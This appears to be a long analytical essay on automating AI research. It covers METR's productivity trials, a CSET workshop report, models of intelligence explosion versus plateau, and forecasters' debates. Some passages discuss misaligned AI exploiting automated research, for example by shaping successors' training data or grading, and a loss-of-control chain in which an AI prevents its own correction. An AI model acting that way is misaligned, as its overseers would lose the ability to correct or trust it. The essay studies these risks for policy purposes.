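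The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The raw difference in average times was 34%, but the 19% estimate is adjusted because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, by the programmers' own forecasts.

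In the screen recordings, programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the tool, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial was too small to prove which causes of the slowdown mattered most, but Becker and colleagues found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the tools did not have.

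Some of these causes wouldn't apply elsewhere, and Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. AI research includes work of that kind, such as writing a quick script for a one-off experiment, as well as work like that in the trial, such as maintaining a company's main training code. The anecdote about 30 minutes is also compatible with the trial, since the researcher had chosen those tasks because AI does them well.

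One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also thought citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

Six months later, CSET cautiously cited the trial as a notable study showing that AI can slow developers down in some cases. Greenblatt and Newman, who helped write the report, had both given feedback on the trial and were well placed to judge it. The report also cited the trial as a warning that subjective impressions can mislead, which applies equally to the report's own anecdotes. Developers who were slower with AI believed they had been faster, so a researcher's sense of having saved time is weak evidence of how much time AI saved.

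METR (2026) reported on a second experiment in February, a month after CSET's report came out. The experiment began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because 30 to 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures, but cannot say by how much.

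In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. In retrospect, they put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The two groups did different work, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff, who know the trial best, gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they have learnt to distrust their impressions.

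The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore out of date as a description of AI tools, but it is still good evidence against measuring the automation of AI research by asking researchers how fast they think they are working.

### Less human oversight

Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automating AI research could increase the risks from AI, both of which they take from earlier work. The first is that people would understand and control less of the research. The argument runs as follows:

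1. AI systems do a growing share of the work. In principle, people could still check all of it closely.
2. In practice, researchers already find it difficult to fully understand what today's systems produce.
3. As AI does more of the research, the process produces fewer results in a form that people can read.
4. Work moves faster and rival companies are close behind, which leaves less time to review what remains.
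5. The company becomes worse at identifying, understanding and preventing harm from its own systems.

None of these steps requires an AI system with bad intentions. One of Owen's interviewees gave an ordinary example, in which an AI agent tries a new method and reports that it failed. Someone who had written the code would have a good sense of whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake, but someone who receives a thousand such reports a day probably won't find out.

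The argument also does not require faster progress. A company could let AI write nearly all its code, gain little overall speed because something else holds it back, and still lose track of how its systems work. This makes it the more robust of the two concerns, since people who expect slow progress can accept it too.

The weakest part is the assumption that only people can check the work. AI systems already judge other AI systems' output on a large scale, and better ones might find errors that people miss. That would help with bugs, though less so if the judge shared the blind spots of the system it was judging. Toner and colleagues describe AI judges as an example of automation but never consider whether these judges might make up for some of the lost oversight.

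The report introduces the risk of misaligned AI with the words "more speculatively". Several attendees emphasised this risk, and the report adds that with less oversight, misaligned agents could "hypothetically" use the automated research process to advance their own goals. It doesn't describe how. Its endnotes cite related work, including a paper on tests for sabotage by AI models and *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper on how narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned.

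The workshop's evidence suggests one possible route, in which a misaligned AI system could influence what future models learn if it created their training environments, filtered their data or graded their answers. The report includes this evidence but does not state the connection.

### Less time to react

The other concern is that faster research would give researchers, executives, policymakers and the public less time to notice a new capability, understand it and decide what to do. The dangers include criminals and terrorists gaining access to better cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and slower social changes such as effects on jobs and on people's relationships with AI. A misaligned system would also be harder to catch in time.

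Faster research may also widen the gap between the best systems inside a company and the best available to the public. Outsiders could then do less to manage the risks, because they would be studying models that were already out of date. The leading companies would also gain power over everyone else. Toner and colleagues point out that this would conflict with OpenAI's stated policy of "iterative deployment", which is based on the view that society needs time to adjust to each improvement.

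Unlike the loss of oversight, this concern depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If progress stayed gradual, regulators and the public would have roughly as much time as they have now. If automated systems started to improve each other quickly, both problems would get worse, because people would have more to review and less time to review it.

Toner and colleagues write that both effects grow with the degree of automation, and that competition will probably lead companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. The prediction about companies is one of the firmest in the report, but they give little evidence for it beyond general market pressure. A company whose automated research produced unreliable models would also have a commercial reason to slow down.

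### The secrecy scenario

The "major strategic surprise" in the report's first takeaway is a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously inside one or more companies while the outside world sees little change, until the resulting systems begin to operate outside those companies and have a very large effect all at once. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them. As those models become better at AI research, they become more valuable as a private advantage, so a company may keep its best one to itself for longer. Companies have no general duty to tell anyone how much of their research is automated.

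Toner and colleagues cite OpenAI's public announcement in October 2025 that it aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. But outsiders would not reliably know how close a company had come to that goal. Some signs would be hard to hide, such as orders for computer chips, new data centres and changes in hiring, and employees may talk. Even so, a government that could see a company's data centres would not know what its models could do.

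The scenario also depends on the effect outside the company being sudden, and the participants disagreed about whether it would be. Some found it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would be good at many other things. Others thought it would need new data and a lot of trial and error in each field, which would give society time to respond. If the second group is right, there would still be a surprise, but it would come more slowly and at first mostly concern AI companies and their competitors.

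### The wording on loss of control

The report's language is more guarded for worse outcomes. The table lists the main claims in logical order.

| Claim | Who makes it | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| People will oversee less of AI research as AI does more of it | The writers, after the workshop discussion | "would likely" |
| Competition will push companies to automate as fast as they can | The writers | "we should expect" |
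| Misaligned AI could use automated research for its own goals | Several attendees | "more speculatively", "hypothetically" |
| People could irreversibly lose control of AI, with extinction as a possible result | Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others, whom the writers quote | "the possibility" |
| Intelligence-explosion scenarios are possible and call for preparation now | "Broad consensus" of participants | possible, with wide disagreement on likelihood |

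The quotation from Bengio, Hinton and their co-writers ends with "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Toner and colleagues introduce it by noting that there is little consensus on what extremely advanced AI would do. They attribute the warning to "some leaders in the field" and neither endorse nor dispute it.

Participants agreed that "intelligence explosion-style scenarios" are possible, which is a claim about how fast AI improves and not about who is in charge afterwards. Someone could accept that claim and still think the main danger would be one country or company with far too much power. The report doesn't show that participants agreed AI might wipe out humanity, though a hurried reader could easily think so because the sentence on consensus comes shortly after the quotation about extinction. Participants also differed on how highly to rank these scenarios among the harms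 from AI.

The takeaway is similarly broad. It refers to systems that "pose extreme risks" without specifying the risks, and "strategic surprise" covers both a rival state's sudden military advantage and a rogue AI. This breadth probably made agreement easier, and it suits national security readers, who already have institutions for dealing with surprise. But two officials could accept the takeaway and prepare for completely different events.

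A full argument for loss of control would need at least four steps. First, an AI system acquires goals that its developers did not want. Second, the developers miss this or fail to act on it. Third, the system has enough ability and access to pursue those goals. Fourth, it can prevent people from correcting it later. The report explains the second step well, mentions the first and third, and leaves out the fourth, which would make the loss irreversible. It gives no probability for any step or for all of them together.

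There is a good case for this restraint. The participants disagreed too widely to settle on a number, and an average of their guesses would have looked more precise than it was. A detailed story about how AI might escape control would also have been easy to dismiss, and policymakers might have dismissed the less speculative concerns along with it.

The call for "preparatory action now" has less support than it needs. Whether a possible outcome justifies action depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much the preparation costs. Toner and colleagues give a sense of how bad it could be, mostly in other people's words, but decline to estimate the likelihood. Their case is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap or worth taking anyway, such as better defences against cyberattacks. It is weaker for expensive measures, and anyone who wanted to restrict automated research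 based on this report would need further arguments to justify doing so.

The word "now" is easier to defend. If the acceleration could happen out of sight and the evidence might not settle the dispute beforehand, a government that waits for clear proof may get it only after the systems are in use.

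## Four models of where automated AI research leads

Workshop participants with strong views on where automation would lead tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated AI research and very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups easily talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. The report therefore sets out four models of how automation might unfold, which Toner and colleagues present as dynamics that might all be at work to different degrees.

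| Model | What AI takes over | Pace of progress | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier (explosion) | A growing share, eventually everything | Keeps accelerating | Drops towards zero |
| Productivity multiplier (fizzle) | A growing share | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Certain kinds of work only | Manageable | Close involvement |
| Expanding pie | Certain kinds of work, while new kinds keep appearing | Possibly very rapid | Central |

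The report presents the models as stylised diagrams without equations. Simple arithmetic shows what would have to be true for each model to hold. The numbers used are illustrative and do not come from the workshop.

### Explosion or fizzle

In the productivity-multiplier model, AI does a growing share of the research. At first this makes research perhaps 20% more productive than with people alone. As AI systems learn to handle longer and more complex tasks, productivity rises to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times that of people alone. Some work remains hard to automate for a while, but research moves so fast that these bottlenecks don't last long. People end up with almost no part in the research and almost no understanding of it, and AI systems become far more capable than people.

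The fizzle version begins the same way, and AI keeps taking over more of the work. But the research yields too little for the computing power and other resources it uses, so capabilities level off. Progress could fizzle even at a laboratory with very few human researchers left. The two versions differ in how much a given amount of research improves capabilities.

Economists measure this with the *returns to R&D*, or r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains r in terms of software efficiency, meaning how well an AI algorithm uses computing power. If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Eth and Davidson define r in nearly the same way, as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

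Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Suppose also that software twice as good provides twice as much research effort, because the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. To double its software again, the company has to multiply its total research to date by 2^(1/r), but it now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, which is 0.71 times if r is 2 and 1.19 times if r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the next four take about 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25 years if r is 2, and about 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 and 2.00 years if r is 0.8.

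| Months needed for | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 87 |

If r is 2, each doubling comes so much faster than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. No real process can do that, so some factor the formula leaves out would have to limit the growth. If r is 0.8, software keeps improving, but the fifth doubling takes twice as long as the first. The early plateau that the report describes would require a much lower r or a limit on how good software can get.

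Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so r could also begin above 1 and later fall below it, producing a burst of rapid progress that then fades. Such a burst might still be large enough to cause most of the harm that people fear from an explosion.

Eth and Davidson argue that the evidence on past algorithmic progress suggests the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r could well be above 1. They also think workarounds may exist for Erdil's objection about computing power and for the months it takes to train a model from scratch. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, however, traces the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence and argues that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. One difficulty is that AI companies have mostly added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard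 to tell from their record what would happen if the number of researchers soared while the chips stayed the same.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that when engineers speed up one part of a system, the unchanged parts soon limit its overall speed. In Toner and colleagues' version, AI automates tasks such as writing code and running experiments but cannot think up whole new research programmes or operate data centres, so full automation never arrives.

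If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does that share 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI does that share instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The share has to be measured by the time the work takes. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, but coding fills only 30% of its researchers' time, AI speeds up 27% of the work. Even instant coding would make the research only 1.4 times as fast. So a company can truthfully announce that AI writes nearly all its code even though its research is only a little faster.

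By the same formula, an explosion that made research 10, 100 or 1,000 times as fast would require the work that still moves at human speed to shrink to at most 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the original total. Transformer reported an estimate, from research based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The upper end would require AI to take over at least 95% of the work. People who expect an explosion and people who expect Amdahl's law to limit the speedup could agree that AI will automate the first 90% of the work and still disagree widely about how fast research will go, because that depends on what happens to the remaining 10%.

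Coming up with research ideas is the leading candidate for the part of AI research that stays hard to automate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, just after the CSET workshop. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many ideas. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. The student added that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. A professor saw no obstacle to automating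 the work of a PhD student.

Owen's interviewees said that forming hypotheses is vital but takes little time. Under Amdahl's law, such a task barely limits the speed of research at first, but becomes a major limit as other tasks are automated. If it takes 5% of a researcher's time, automating everything else can make research at most 20 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that a company keeps doing the same mix of work. If writing code and running experiments took almost no labor, the company might test a thousand mediocre ideas instead of picking ten promising ones, and so rely less on the skill that AI lacks. But each test uses computing power, so only a company with spare chips could do this. Toner and colleagues list compute as a possible bottleneck alongside hard-to-automate tasks.

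### The expanding pie

In the expanding-pie model, the list of research tasks grows, whereas Amdahl's law treats it as fixed. Each time AI automates some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. If AI takes over the work of 90 researchers in a laboratory of 100, and those 90 all move on to new work of equal value, the laboratory now does the work of 190 people.

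In *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner explained why sceptics find this natural. Computers have been taking over the lower-level parts of programming for decades. Programmers no longer punch cards or write much assembly code, and they found other things to do. On this view, AI that writes code is the next step in the same process, and people always occupy the outer band of tasks.

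The history supports this model less than it seems to, because an AI system might learn the new tasks that people move on to. A compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, could never do that. The model holds only if people find new tasks faster than AI learns them, and a company that trains its models on its own researchers' work will be trying to make AI learn them at least as fast.

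Toner identified two core disagreements from the workshop. The first is whether AI will take over everything people do in AI research. She thinks the most extreme feedback loop probably requires this, because even brilliant researchers directing many AI agents would have to digest the results before the next round could start. The second is how soon other bottlenecks would appear if AI did take over everything.

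The models also differ in whether they raise the report's two main concerns, which are that people will have little oversight of AI research and little time to react. An explosion would raise both. A fizzle could still remove most human oversight, even though progress later slows. With an expanding pie, researchers would know what was going on, but the public and government might have very little time to adjust. Only Amdahl's law is fairly reassuring about both concerns, provided that the tasks left to people include checking the work.

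### Evidence that fits both views

Toner and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as an example of the view that AI will progress rapidly to superintelligence, and *AI as Normal Technology* as an example of the view that it will plateau while still falling short of people in at least some key areas. By the end of the workshop, they had concluded that evidence would be unlikely to settle the dispute in advance. Each view includes assumptions that explain why events will return to the expected path even after a surprise.

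Someone who expects slow progress could see the difficulty that AI models had with operating a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that the models only lack good software tools, and that their performance will jump once they have them. The rising share of research tasks that AI can do is also open to both interpretations. People who expect fast progress think each newly automated task helps automate the next. People who expect slow progress suspect that AI is taking over the tasks that are unusually easy to define and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will sooner reach tasks that are much harder to automate.

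Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows when this is a problem. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to an explosion and 30% to a plateau, and then sees AI become much better at coding. She thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if an explosion was coming and an 80% chance if a plateau was. Her new belief in an explosion is 0.7 × 0.9 divided by (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 72%, which is barely higher than before because she expected the improvement either way. If the chances had been 60% and 10%, her belief would have risen to 93%.

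A sceptic who starts at 30% would move to about 33% on the evidence about coding, so the gap between the two would stay at 40 points. The stronger evidence would move him to 72% and cut the gap to 21 points. It would take about 15 weak observations to match one strong one, and they would have to be independent. Rising scores on a series of benchmarks aren't independent, since one good training method can raise them all.

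This also assumes that both people agree on the chances. In the mouse-and-keyboard example they don't, because they disagree about how to interpret a failure. The same failure could then leave one person's belief unchanged and strongly confirm the other's.

Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that Ryan Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic argued so fiercely in the workshop's opening session that they carried on through the coffee break. Carlini kept asking the others when their predictions would first differ, and they found that they largely agreed about 2026 and 2027. Toner was glad of this, but their agreement also meant it would be hard to tell early on whether a runaway loop had begun.

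Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what would change their minds. Eight pointed to coding abilities, such as writing 10,000 lines without an error. Five mentioned demonstrations such as success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of a new algorithm. Someone who expects a plateau could accept most of these and still expect one. Others proposed more decisive signs, such as AI making researchers ten times as productive, or companies no longer needing researchers at all. A sceptic would find those harder to dismiss, but the change would be well under way by the time they appeared.

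The finding is convincing for the next few years, though some of the difficulty comes from how loosely people state their views. A forecast that AI will do 95% of a laboratory's research work by 2029 can be proved wrong in a way that an undated forecast of fast progress can't.

### Whether the skill carries over

Participants disagreed about what the resulting systems could do in other fields even if AI research became fully automatic. AI research requires skills such as writing code, processing data, running experiments, finding better algorithms and managing computing resources. Toner and colleagues ask how far these skills would help with biomedicine, manufacturing, running a company or persuading people.

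One obstacle is *last-mile data*, the information about a particular job that a model needs to do that job well. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research and much less about anything else. The report gives the example of OpenAI engineers who work directly with customers, including farmers in Iowa during a project with the tractor maker John Deere. A company might therefore automate its own research completely and still struggle to use the resulting systems on a farm.

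How serious this is depends partly on *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. In the optimistic view Toner described in the interview, an AI that is very good at AI research could train a model to do anything, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Good synthetic data might also fill some of the gaps, according to a note in the report.

Another obstacle is *serial experimentation*. In many fields, even the best experts cannot reach an answer by reasoning alone, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If developing a drug takes ten successive six-month rounds of tests, the work takes five years. An AI that learned more from each round might need only five rounds, but each would still take six months.

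Abhi Mahajan, who builds AI models for cancer treatment at the company Noetik, gave drug toxicity as an example on the same episode of The Cognitive Revolution. AI has improved quickly at mathematics and code because checking answers takes almost no resources. A drug's toxicity is harder to check because it may show up within seconds or only after years, it can depend on the dose and the species, and researchers mostly have to observe it in living animals. Mahajan added that tens of thousands of PhD students already produce good ideas that nobody can afford to test.

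Simulation and automation could remove some of these delays. Engineers already train many robots in simulation, and some materials-science laboratories run physical experiments automatically. Toner and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how well either approach will work in other fields. If these approaches work widely, automated AI research could quickly produce systems with very general abilities, but if they don't, large effects outside the companies would lag behind automation inside them.

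Toner leans sceptical, at least where success depends on people and institutions. A system that transformed the world through software alone would have to persuade enough voters to accept new data centres, for example, which she considers a different skill. Prakash, one of the episode's two hosts, suggested that better algorithms can get more out of old equipment, as when DSL brought fast internet to existing copper telephone lines. Toner replied that this would work in some places but not in others, such as on a warship from the 1960s.

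Davidson, one of the best-known proponents of the explosion argument, told Transformer that he doubts data will hold up AI research itself, because the companies that build the models also produce the relevant data, mainly examples of people doing AI research. This argument covers only AI research, so Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who expects the need for real-world data to be a major speed limit, could accept it and still expect that limit in other fields.

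This dispute should be easier to settle than the one about explosions and plateaus, because researchers can already give an AI system an unfamiliar task and measure how much data it needs. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, how useful training in simulation is in practice, and whether automated data collection succeeds. Toner said this question gets too little discussion, and she is probably right, since the answer determines whether an explosion inside an AI company would affect the whole world.

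### A map without probabilities

The report explains what participants disagreed about much better than how much they disagreed. It gives no probabilities or count of who favoured each model, so readers can't tell the relative sizes of the two clusters or check later how accurate the participants' forecasts were.

The four models also don't clearly describe an important possibility, that AI might level off well above human ability. Host Nathan Labenz suggested this outcome on the podcast, and Toner, the lead organiser, replied that it was close to her own default expectation. The explosion model has no plateau, the fizzle model has an early one, and people in the slow cluster expect AI to fall short of humans in some key areas. Toner and her colleagues ask how high the ceiling might be, but they don't include her view as a scenario.

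Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she finds it helpful to think of AI progress as an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens. She asks how long the early part lasts, how steep the middle is and how high the top is. Most people give the fast answer to all three questions or the slow answer to all three. She finds mixed cases more interesting, such as a steep rise to a low ceiling or a gradual rise to a high one. She suspects that the ceiling is high but that reaching it requires slow integration into the rest of the economy, with new sensors and new data. She did not put this framework in the report, where it would have made it easier to see that each of the two clusters combines separate beliefs.

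For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make good predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. Neither group's views changed much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

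That study was about catastrophe, not the automation of research, but it supports CSET's finding that near-term evidence may not settle such disputes. The institute's participants could say how much a piece of evidence would matter to them, whereas CSET could only say that it might not matter enough. CSET's organisers could have asked each participant to divide 100 points among the four models and a fifth option for anything else. They could then have published the full spread of answers rather than an average, which would have hidden the disagreement.

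Field and colleagues use a method between the two, reporting counts and grouping answers by type of employer. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture of scepticism after decades of broken promises in AI, and one said that raising the subject could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Other interviewees noted that people who already believe in automated AI research tend to join the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

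Only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, the sample was not random, one person developed the categories, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers for the charts. Despite these weaknesses, the study's split by employer is a reason for caution about the workshop, because CSET doesn't say whether its two clusters also followed employers. If they did, the workshop's disagreement may reflect where people work as much as what they know.

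### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Through 2026, economists and others tried to turn the dispute into something they could calculate. In a short research note published in July, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discussed the difficulty of defining "recursive self-improvement" (METR 2026). Some people, including Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for systems that improve with no human help at all. It has already begun by the loosest definition but not by the strictest. Cunningham and Whitfill therefore ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up on its own.

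The paper behind the note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists, 2026), models AI progress as a network of effects in which better models speed up research and faster research leads to better models. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

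This relaxes the assumption, used in the arithmetic about r, that software twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. If r is 2 but doubling the software raises research effort by only 32%, an elasticity of 0.4, the product of r and the elasticity is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Progress can therefore fizzle despite an apparently explosive value of r if AI adds less to research than its general improvement suggests. METR's note calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the calculation.

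Cunningham and colleagues estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the loops are not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. They distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from *broad* ones that matter across the economy. Their model therefore allows for the outcome that sceptics at the workshop described, in which AI gets better at AI research without getting much better at anything else.

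*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what would happen if AI took over research in several sectors. It considers a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one research field helps others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a *singularity*, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation spreads fast enough.

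Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers, and they are compatible because one estimates how strong the feedback is today and the other begins after software research is fully automated. The six-year figure assumes full automation, so it doesn't help settle whether full automation will happen, which was one of the two core disagreements at the workshop. The figure could matter to someone who accepts that full automation will happen but expects other bottlenecks to make it harmless.

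The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether growth of this kind is as easy to reach as such models suggest. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Growth can only run to infinity if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With r = 2, for example, if the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours. An improvement that requires training a large model from scratch, which takes months, could not happen that fast.

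Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If each cycle takes six months and successive cycles make software 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times better, software would be almost 33,000 times better after two and a half years. An increase of that size would overwhelm a government's institutions just as surely as a mathematical singularity, so ruling out a singularity should give a government little reassurance.

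Other sceptics expect inefficiency to weaken the loop in which AI improves AI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects large and socially disruptive changes from AI within a few years, but he argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. He thinks models will become central to AI development, but that companies will see more waste and repetition as they add agents and computing power to a problem. This resembles Amdahl's law, except that the limit comes from lost efficiency throughout the process rather than from one task that is hard to speed up.

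Cunningham and Whitfill discuss similar reasons why an acceleration might not last. Data could run short, as could computing power for training, running models and doing experiments. AI might also improve only at algorithms, or only at research and development. In METR's note, they judge that the evidence for any one of these is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft, so the estimate that the loops are currently too weak is a poor guide to how much stronger they would have to become, or how soon that could happen.

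## An essay by opposed forecasters that grew out of the workshop

Two texts from April 2025 had come to represent the fast and slow views that divided the workshop. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI research automates itself and leads to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world profoundly but gradually. Seven months later, writers from both sides published a joint essay on what they agreed about, and some of those points can now be checked.

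### What each side expects from automated AI research

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, because whoever automates the most research will move fastest. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which is progress from better methods rather than more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much of this progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

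| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outdoes the best human coders, faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Leaves most human staff with little to contribute | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outdoes every human at AI research | 50 |

The story allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples because experiments need computing power. In June algorithmic progress is 10 times as fast as normal, but AI progress as a whole is only about five times as fast, because half of normal progress comes from adding chips, which the AI doesn't speed up. Kokotajlo and his co-writers therefore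 accept something like Amdahl's law, but they expect AI to take over so much of the research, including the judgement about what to try next, that progress becomes extremely fast.

In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that a long causal chain separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into new methods, products, early adoption and wider adaptation. Automated research speeds up only the beginning of this chain. They think AI improving itself would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, and better technical design can't remove them.

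The essay's best example is the self-driving car, which improves through a feedback loop in which better software allows more driving, which yields better data. The program AlphaZero learned chess through the same kind of loop in a few hours by playing against itself, but developing self-driving cars has taken over two decades because safety limits how far developers can scale up each round.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may therefore have developed slowly because current AI learns poorly from data, which better research could fix. The reply also argues that slow adoption hardly matters for an intelligence explosion, because AI companies are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and quick to use their latest models.

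The second argument works well for the opening stage of an explosion, which needs only a few companies. For the rest of the economy, the AI Futures Project relies largely on superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that companies could build such a system without first getting slow feedback from the real world. Both positions are coherent, but they differ on whether superintelligence can come before that feedback.

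### The search for an early disagreement

At the CSET workshop, Nicholas Carlini asked when the two sides' predictions would first differ, and no one named a point in the near term. This surprised him, Thomas Larsen and Kapoor, since they disagreed "(wildly!)" about the long term. Carlini wrote a first draft of an essay from conversations there, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on 12 November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement, though some disagreement remains on most of them.

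The first is that AI will be a normal technology until *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply. Until then, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. The *AI 2027* writers add in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will develop strong AGI in a laboratory, and concede that their framework will have failed if companies build and deploy it within a decade.

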